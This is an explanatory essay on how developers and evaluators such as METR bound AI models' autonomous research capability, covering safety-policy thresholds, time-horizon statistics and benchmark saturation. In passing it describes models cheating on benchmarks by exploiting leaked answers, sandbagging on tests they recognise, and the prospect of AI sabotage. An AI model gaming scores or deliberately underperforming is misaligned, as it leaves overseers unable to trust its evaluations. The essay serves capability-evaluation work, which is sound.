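# How evaluators put an upper bound on what AI models can do on their own

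## What it means to put an upper bound on a model's autonomy

An AI model's autonomous capability is what it can accomplish over many steps, with tools and without human help. Answering a question about a computer program takes much less of this capability than taking a rough research idea, writing the code to test it, running the experiment, noticing that the numbers look wrong and tracking down the bug. To do this kind of work, a model needs a scaffold, the software developers use to give it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so any measurement of autonomous capability covers the model and scaffold together.

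Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, all have safety policies that single out AI research as a kind of work to watch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, tests of automated research start with AI research. One reason is that AI research probably suits current models and is easier to assess than other fields. The other is that faster AI research could very quickly bring about every other danger on the company's list, such as help with building biological weapons.

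To decide whether a model is safe to release, developers need an upper bound on its ability, meaning a level that the model does not exceed, as far as the evidence shows and with a stated degree of confidence. The score in a product announcement can be an average over many runs, because customers want to know how the model usually performs. An upper bound must cover the most the model could do, perhaps with better tools or more attempts than the testers gave it. A typical score that is slightly too low loses the developer some sales, but an upper bound that is too low may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

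Developers need upper bounds because of how the policies are structured. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes policies under which training a model with capability X is considered unsafe unless risk mitigation Y is in place. X is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or analysis. A developer that has not yet built Y has to rule X out by showing with enough confidence that its model is below the threshold.

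A developer's first argument that a model is safe is often that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Anthropic says the case for safety against sabotage by models with unintended goals "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer has to add monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

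### The three developers' thresholds

Anthropic's current wording took effect on July 8, 2026 and sets out two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is met if the company's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.

The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. It compares that rate with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and also with the fastest progress it has seen under those conditions over at least three model generations. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

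Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the rate squares the increase over a given period. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold increase in effective scale. At double the rate, the increase over the same period would be about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough in itself, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

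Anthropic has changed this threshold many times. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without help. In October 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint for further testing and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach one if it could do the whole job of a junior AI researcher, and the other if it could make effective scaling dramatically faster. In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It found that readers could take this to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April it specified that it meant faster progress.

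The July revision addressed the case in which AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because a steady trend may well stay steady. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These revisions changed what an upper bound has to cover. A test could in principle show that a model fell short of the entry-level threshold, because that threshold concerned what the model could do. The pace condition concerns a company's whole research effort, so testing one model cannot rule out that the condition has been met.

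The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" more broadly.

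The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One covers a model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other covers a model that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

The thresholds differ in what they measure as well as in how high they are set. OpenAI's High level is based on uplift, meaning how much using AI increases the speed or value of people's work, so a model could reach it while still needing constant supervision. Evidence that a model cannot replace a researcher would satisfy part of Anthropic's policy but would not show whether the model has reached OpenAI's High level.

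### Why failures prove less than successes

A single success is enough to show that a model has an ability. If a model once completes a week's research project without help, later failures show only that it can't do so reliably.

The success has to be genuine. Models sometimes cheat, getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a case from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. An improved detector flagged 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The model could solve most of these problems without cheating, so throwing out every suspicious pass would have understated its ability.

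Failure supports a claim of inability only with the help of further premises.

**The tasks are no harder than the dangerous work.** If a model fails at something that any automated researcher would have to manage, the failure is evidence that it can't automate research. A model can fail a test that is harder than the dangerous work and still be dangerous, so evaluators prefer tasks somewhat easier than that work. The drawback is that models pass easy tasks long before they reach the threshold, so a pass proves little about whether a model has reached it.

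**The model was tested near its best.** Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. For Opus 4.6 it tested several snapshots taken during training, including versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better in one field and some in another, so Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores. This may overstate what the released model can do, but an upper bound should err on the high side.

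An upper bound assumes that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test. Sandbagging becomes a more serious possibility when a model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". More effort from the testers does not necessarily help, because a better prompt can help a confused model succeed, but a sandbagging model may deliberately fail with that prompt too.

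**The margin allows for improvement before the next test.** Further training or a better scaffold could push a model that scored just below the threshold over it. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The revised policy asked for informal estimates of future gains, and for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

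In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold. It made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early. The change also made the result depend more on the company's judgment, since someone has to decide what "sufficiently far" means.

### What twenty failures show

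Even when every premise holds, a limited number of attempts leaves room for luck. Suppose a model attempts one task 20 times, each attempt independent of the others, and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The evidence is compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. At any higher rate, the model would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such experiments.

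A 14% limit is low enough for some purposes but not for others. A model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which matters if somebody can easily retry and recognise the attempt that worked. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take 299 failures in a row, which is easy to arrange for a quiz question but very expensive for a task that runs for hours.

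The limit also applies only to that task and that setup. If all 20 attempts failed because the scaffold lacked one tool, they are closer to one failure than to 20 independent ones, and a tester who adds the tool has to run a new set of attempts.

### The kinds of evidence

Since no single test satisfies all the premises, developers and outside evaluators combine several kinds of evidence. Task suites are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that evaluators run on many models. Evaluators use some of these suites to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. Elicitation studies estimate how far such scores fall short of a model's best. In a staff survey, a developer asks its own employees what a model can do. Randomised trials measure uplift by comparing people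 working with AI to people working without it. Records of use show how much work a company hands to its models. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score for general ability, and if that score starts rising faster, AI research may be speeding up. Some outside assessors also get access to company data and check the developer's conclusions against it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Alan Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, including the number of researchers a company employs and the share of its research spending that goes to capital. The paper argues that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that different metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses. This seems right as long as the weaknesses differ. If a survey and a task suite both miss the same slow, messy parts of research, their results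 will be wrong even though they agree.

### The case that fixed benchmarks are running out

Lawrence Chan, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that fixed benchmarks are becoming less useful as upper bounds because models are saturating them, meaning that they solve nearly all the tasks. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was extremely hard for models in early 2024 but was saturated about a year later. Newer suites of long tasks helped for a while. By early 2026, though, the best models could reliably do all but a dozen or so of the tasks in METR's own suite, and Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with an upper 95% limit of 60 hours.

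Anthropic ran into the same problem with the same model. It could have ruled out the entry-level research threshold if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain benchmark cutoffs, but the model roughly reached them. Anthropic ruled the threshold out anyway, mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of employees (16 of them, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Anthropic wrote that confident rule-outs were becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid depending on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much as if the model had crossed the threshold. This approach is sensible when the extra safeguard is a document, but it is harder to copy when the safeguard takes years of security work.

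Chan argues that replacing saturated tasks with harder ones is expensive and slow. To measure how long 50 new 32-hour tasks take people, evaluators need skilled humans to complete them. With two people per task, that is 3,200 hours of specialist work, which Chan estimated would cost upwards of a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The work also takes so long that models may saturate the suite before it is finished. If progress continued at its current rate, Chan expected that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

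Evaluators could instead use open research problems, which nobody has to pay a human to solve first. But once a solution is public, it can enter the training data, so evaluators have to test all current models at the same time. Open problems also suit some fields better than others. A model may be very good at proving theorems and still be poor at running a long, untidy engineering project, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence about whether a model can automate AI research.

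Chan saw limits in the other methods too. Uplift trials take months, and new models come out faster than that. Outsiders may distrust a survey that a developer runs on its own staff. Outside assessment was still new, and it depends on the public trusting the assessors.

Even with better tests, looking for a reassuring upper bound assumes that the model is in fact below the threshold. If models keep improving, that assumption will eventually be false, and an accurate measurement will no longer be reassuring. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10, 2026 Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it. Anthropic based its determination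 on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It still placed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

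## Task suites and the time-horizon estimate

A percentage score on a task suite doesn't show how hard the failed tasks are, so it can't be an upper bound by itself. METR's 50% time horizon addresses this by measuring difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR revised its tasks in January and November 2026.

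### Timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. A few came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. Another 66 were single steps lasting a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023.

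One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a script to convert between them. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics chip that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task, so each one needs a clear right answer or a measurable target.

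To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. They worked in the same environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. METR's staff timed the shortest tasks. There were more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours (the square root of 2 × 8) instead of the ordinary average of five. METR had no usable timing for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths. Every RE-Bench task instead counts as eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

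### From passes and failures to a horizon

The model then attempts each task several times. METR made eight runs per task in 2025 and has since cut this to six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. Each run is either a pass or a failure, so partial progress on a hard task usually earns no credit. Before the scores become final, reviewers check any runs that look like cheating.

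Models pass short tasks more often than long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and p is the model's predicted chance of passing it. METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β is the slope, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

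Some tasks closely resemble each other, so a model that passes one will probably pass the rest. METR groups these into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four tasks therefore has twice the influence of a single task on its own, instead of four times.

Suppose that the fit gives a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length (in other words, the logarithms in the formula are to base 2). To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so:

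0.6 × log2(8 / t) = 1.386

log2(8 / t) = 2.31

t = 8 / 2^2.31 ≈ 1.6 hours

A model with an 8-hour horizon is therefore dependable, in the weak sense of passing four times out of five, only on tasks of about an hour and a half. The same curve also extends a long way in the other direction:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
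| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |
| 240 hours | 5% |

The bottom half of this table matters most for an upper bound. On this curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would still complete almost a quarter of 32-hour tasks, and its success rate wouldn't fall to 5% until tasks took a person about six working weeks. None of METR's suites up to early 2026 had any tasks that long, so this part of the curve is entirely extrapolated.

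Finally, METR calculates a confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task, and fits the curve again. In 2025 it did this 10,000 times. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. It accounts for chance in which tasks were in the suite and how the runs went, but it doesn't account for error in the human times.

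### What the horizon does and doesn't measure

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. People often mistake it for how long a model can work on its own, but models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks whose length matches its time horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it passed about a third in every run, failed about a third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries therefore help less than they would if every failure were bad luck, in which case a few more attempts would get the model through nearly every task.

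The human in the comparison is someone new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Anthropic's threshold is about replacing its own researchers, who know their codebase well. If the same ratio applied there, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of their work. The horizon would then be a generous estimate of what a model could take over from them, although a handful of issues from one organisation is limited evidence.

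### The trend up to January 2026

The best model in the 2025 study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Since 2019, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 212 days, with an uncertainty interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon is too long, but the rate of growth hardly changes.

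METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, brought the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

The extra long tasks helped lower the upper limit of the time-horizon estimate. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of about 21 hours. On the new suite, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours.

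The revision also changed the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so growth looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the trend probably changed because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The models had not changed, so the shift shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks.

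### How saturation destroys the upper limit

The upper end of the interval depends on failures at long tasks. If a model fails nearly every task over four hours, the curve has to fall below 50% before that point, whichever tasks the bootstrap draws. If the model passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, there is very little data on where the curve falls below 50%.

A simplified case shows how much one task can change the estimate. If the slope is again 0.6 and the long end of the suite consists of five 16-hour tasks, the curve for a model that passes three of them crosses 50% at about 26 hours. Passing a fourth moves the crossing point to about 79 hours, which triples the estimate. METR's real fit is steadier because it uses the whole suite, but it has the same problem when a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks.

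METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, while Lawrence Chan's *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts its upper limit at 60 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the suite had 19 software engineering tasks rated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

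An evaluator could have used the measurement of Opus 4.5 to rule out a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, because its upper limit was about 12 hours. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 was above 40 hours, even though the best estimate was still far below that, so the improvement METR made in January gave a low enough limit for only one generation of models.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it gave the horizon as "at least 16 hours", because only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, while a developer needs an upper bound to rule something out. METR had anticipated the problem in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), where it said that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it would have to build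 new ones.

### The November 2026 update

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on November 20, 2026. They report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

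METR's update includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes some open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models did worse.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, roughly half the original study's 212 days and between the two January estimates of 131 and 89 days. A rougher check gives a similar answer. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours over 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The two horizons come from different tasks, so this rate needn't match the fitted trend exactly.

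With the longer tasks, METR can again estimate a horizon where it could previously give only a minimum, but the estimate may not stay useful for long. At this rate a horizon grows about 3.2-fold in six months, so a best horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would become about 86 hours by May 2027. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their own earlier trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. On the November trend, the best public models would reach it around September 2027.

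Forecasts like these call for some caution. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing Opus 4.6's results, she decided this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The November figure is much closer to her first prediction. Perhaps the nearly saturated suite made Opus 4.6 look stronger than it was, or perhaps the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same length. Either way, a model's results on a saturated suite were a poor guide to how it would do on longer tasks.

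The update also covers only public models. A developer deciding whether to use a new model internally needs an upper bound on what that model can do on its own, and the published trend can give only a rough idea of what that bound might be.

### Whether horizons of weeks mean anything

The time horizon may also stop working as an upper bound as it gets longer. METR defines a task as a piece of work that people can't easily split into independent parts, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that there may not be many very long tasks under this definition. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a team can divide a month-long software project quite well, and almost always divides one that takes several person-years.

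If so, a model that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Some copies would act as managers and assign the pieces, while others did the work and kept records. A measured horizon of 80 hours would then not be an upper bound on what a group of agents could achieve.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that they never write down. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for strangers to carry it out might take two months. But she thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for many software projects. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. That measure seems better suited to judging whether AI can replace a research group, though timing whole teams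 would cost far more than timing individuals.

### How much depends on the analysis

Besides choosing tasks, METR has to make several decisions about how to turn passes and failures into a horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) tests how much these decisions matter. It followed the discovery that an unneeded penalty in the calculation had made all the curves too shallow. Fixing this mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

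Surprisingly, failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of them, which gives every model the same slope, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

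Excluding publicly available tasks made little difference to most models' time horizons, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that the drop probably just reflected how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

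| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures are lower than the headline number, which suggests that the standard method is more likely to overstate the 50% horizon than to understate it. That is the better direction to err in for an upper bound, but it doesn't make the upper limit any tighter. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and every figure in the table lies inside the published interval.

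Most of these changes increase the 80% horizon, by contrast. A developer that wants to show a model isn't dependable enough to work alone should therefore be wary of a short 80% horizon, which may be partly due to the flat curve.

### Errors in the human times

The whole approach has a weakness that the noise correction in the table addresses: METR doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take. It estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four.

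Random errors like these don't cancel out at the long end of the suite, because the tasks with the highest ratings are disproportionately those whose ratings are too high. A model that passes them therefore gets credit for longer work than it did. METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more noise to the data, seeing how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Under the standard fit, this suggested that the true horizon for Opus 4.6 was 25% to 40% shorter than estimated. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any value from zero to 60%.

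Another error instead makes the estimated horizons too short. METR estimates a task's length by averaging only people's successful attempts, and in the 2025 data just 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If someone works for six hours and gives up, the attempt doesn't affect the estimate, although it's good evidence that the task is hard. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, includes the failed attempts, which lengthens the task estimates and raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour horizon would become about 15 to 18 hours.

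The same reanalysis treats the human times as uncertain instead of exact, which widens the intervals by 14%. The timings could also all be wrong in the same direction, for example because METR's contractors were unusually fast. In the reanalysis, a shared error as large as the typical difference between individuals would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, so an estimated horizon of 12 hours could really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

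Doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as its rating, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If METR had tended to give its harder tasks to its stronger people, the ratings for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than they appear to be. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

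The trend may also be less regular than it looks, because human time doesn't convert evenly into difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. METR's assumption roughly holds outside that range, but there could be another flat stretch among tasks longer than those in the data. If a model reached one, its horizon could jump after only a small improvement in ability, and a safety margin measured in hours would be much thinner than it seemed. Fithian recommends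 publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks.

The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizon itself. But to rule out a threshold at a given moment, an evaluator has to rely on the horizon. The doubling time is mainly useful for estimating how soon the evaluator will need to test again.

### Anthropic's own suites

Anthropic's benchmark cut-offs, which Opus 4.6 roughly reached in February 2026, are a more direct way to rule out automated research. When it tested that model, Anthropic had two internal suites of AI research tasks, plus the harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real issues in open-source software. The first internal suite had six tasks:

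- optimising kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips
- forecasting time series
- a text-based reinforcement learning problem
- training a language model
- training a four-legged robot with reinforcement learning
- writing a novel compiler

Because the model had reached the cut-offs, the decision required careful judgement, as it had for Opus 4.5. The Takeoff Intel team wrote a report on the model's capabilities, another internal team reviewed and criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic said it might build longer tasks, but that evaluations might also have to rely more on expert judgement, as they already did for other risks.

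The RE-Bench results suggest one reason why suites like this saturate early. METR found that between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate on two of the public RE-Bench tasks rose from 0% to 100% (training a small chat model with reinforcement learning) and from 25% to 100% (a task about writing code for programming contests). METR observed that RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems and that Opus 4.6 seemed particularly good at these, including the ones in Anthropic's evaluations. In an optimisation problem, the model can try something, measure whether a number improved and try again, but it has no such number to guide it when choosing which experiment is worth running. A suite with many optimisation problems can therefore reach its cut-off while the model is still well short of replacing a researcher. This errs on the side of caution, because it makes the developer examine the model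 more closely, but the suite can then no longer show how far below the threshold the model is.

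## What task scores miss about real work

Nearly every task suite has a gap between its tasks and real work, like the one between passing optimisation problems and replacing a researcher. Scores can overstate or understate what a model could do at work, and understating it is more dangerous when evaluators are setting an upper bound.

### How test tasks differ from work

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) contrasts these with ordinary workplace tasks, which depend on other tasks and other people. Goals may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the job was done well.

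The 2025 study that introduced the time horizon listed five ways its tasks differ from real work. Software scores all of the tasks, and none of them involves other agents. Few of them limit the resources a model can use or penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it. The study also rated tasks on 16 factors that make work messy. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do much better, but METR still describes its tasks as much cleaner than economically valuable work.

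Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR (2026), a note on the study's limitations by one of its main authors, reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Sometimes human time doesn't predict success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it.

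Training makes the difference larger. In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the passes. Any task that software can score can therefore also be used for training. According to the same note, a benchmark that didn't overestimate real-world performance at all would have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training problems, which is hard to achieve.

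*How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, argues that progress on the time-horizon chart may not carry over to other work. Most of the tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning problems, and OpenAI has said that it targets these skills in its coding models. The range contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra passes lengthened a model's horizon considerably. The essay doesn't accuse the companies of training for the chart, since they have other reasons to want these skills. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly warns that the acceleration it found in AI progress was mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may be weaker elsewhere.

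### Code that passes the tests but fails review

The most direct way to measure the gap is to have both software and a person score the same work. METR (2025) did this with a small set of real software tasks from its randomised trial of AI assistance. The AI agent's code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review.

Tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to check. A reviewer can also reject code because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or doesn't fit the rest of the project. These faults matter to a company that wants to use the code, but they are weaker evidence that the model can't do the work. A model that leaves out documentation when the tests don't require it might write good documentation if asked. To use failed reviews in an upper bound, an evaluator would have to tell the model the reviewers' standards and let it revise its work.

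Companies' own records suggest that the gap still exists. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap using 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google calculated from internal use. For the same models, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures would be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

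These ratios compare rather different things. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a capability index, not a measurement on METR's tasks. The internal tasks may also include some that nobody could complete as requested, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum to the essay. Impossible tasks can greatly lower an 80% horizon. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%, and a model that failed any of the others would have no 80% horizon. The records are good evidence that models are less dependable at work than on benchmarks, but the factor of 133 is a poor guide to how much to discount a score.

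Even without this gap, a 50% success rate is too low for many kinds of work. The METR note says that people may need success rates above 98% before handing over tasks that are hard to check or where mistakes have serious consequences. It also says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. A model that needs half as many interventions probably fails in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

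### MirrorCode and the open-ended challenges

On easily checked work, a model can also complete tasks far longer than its headline horizon. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, agents must recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. In May 2026, by comparison, the highest horizon on METR's chart was "at least 16 hours".

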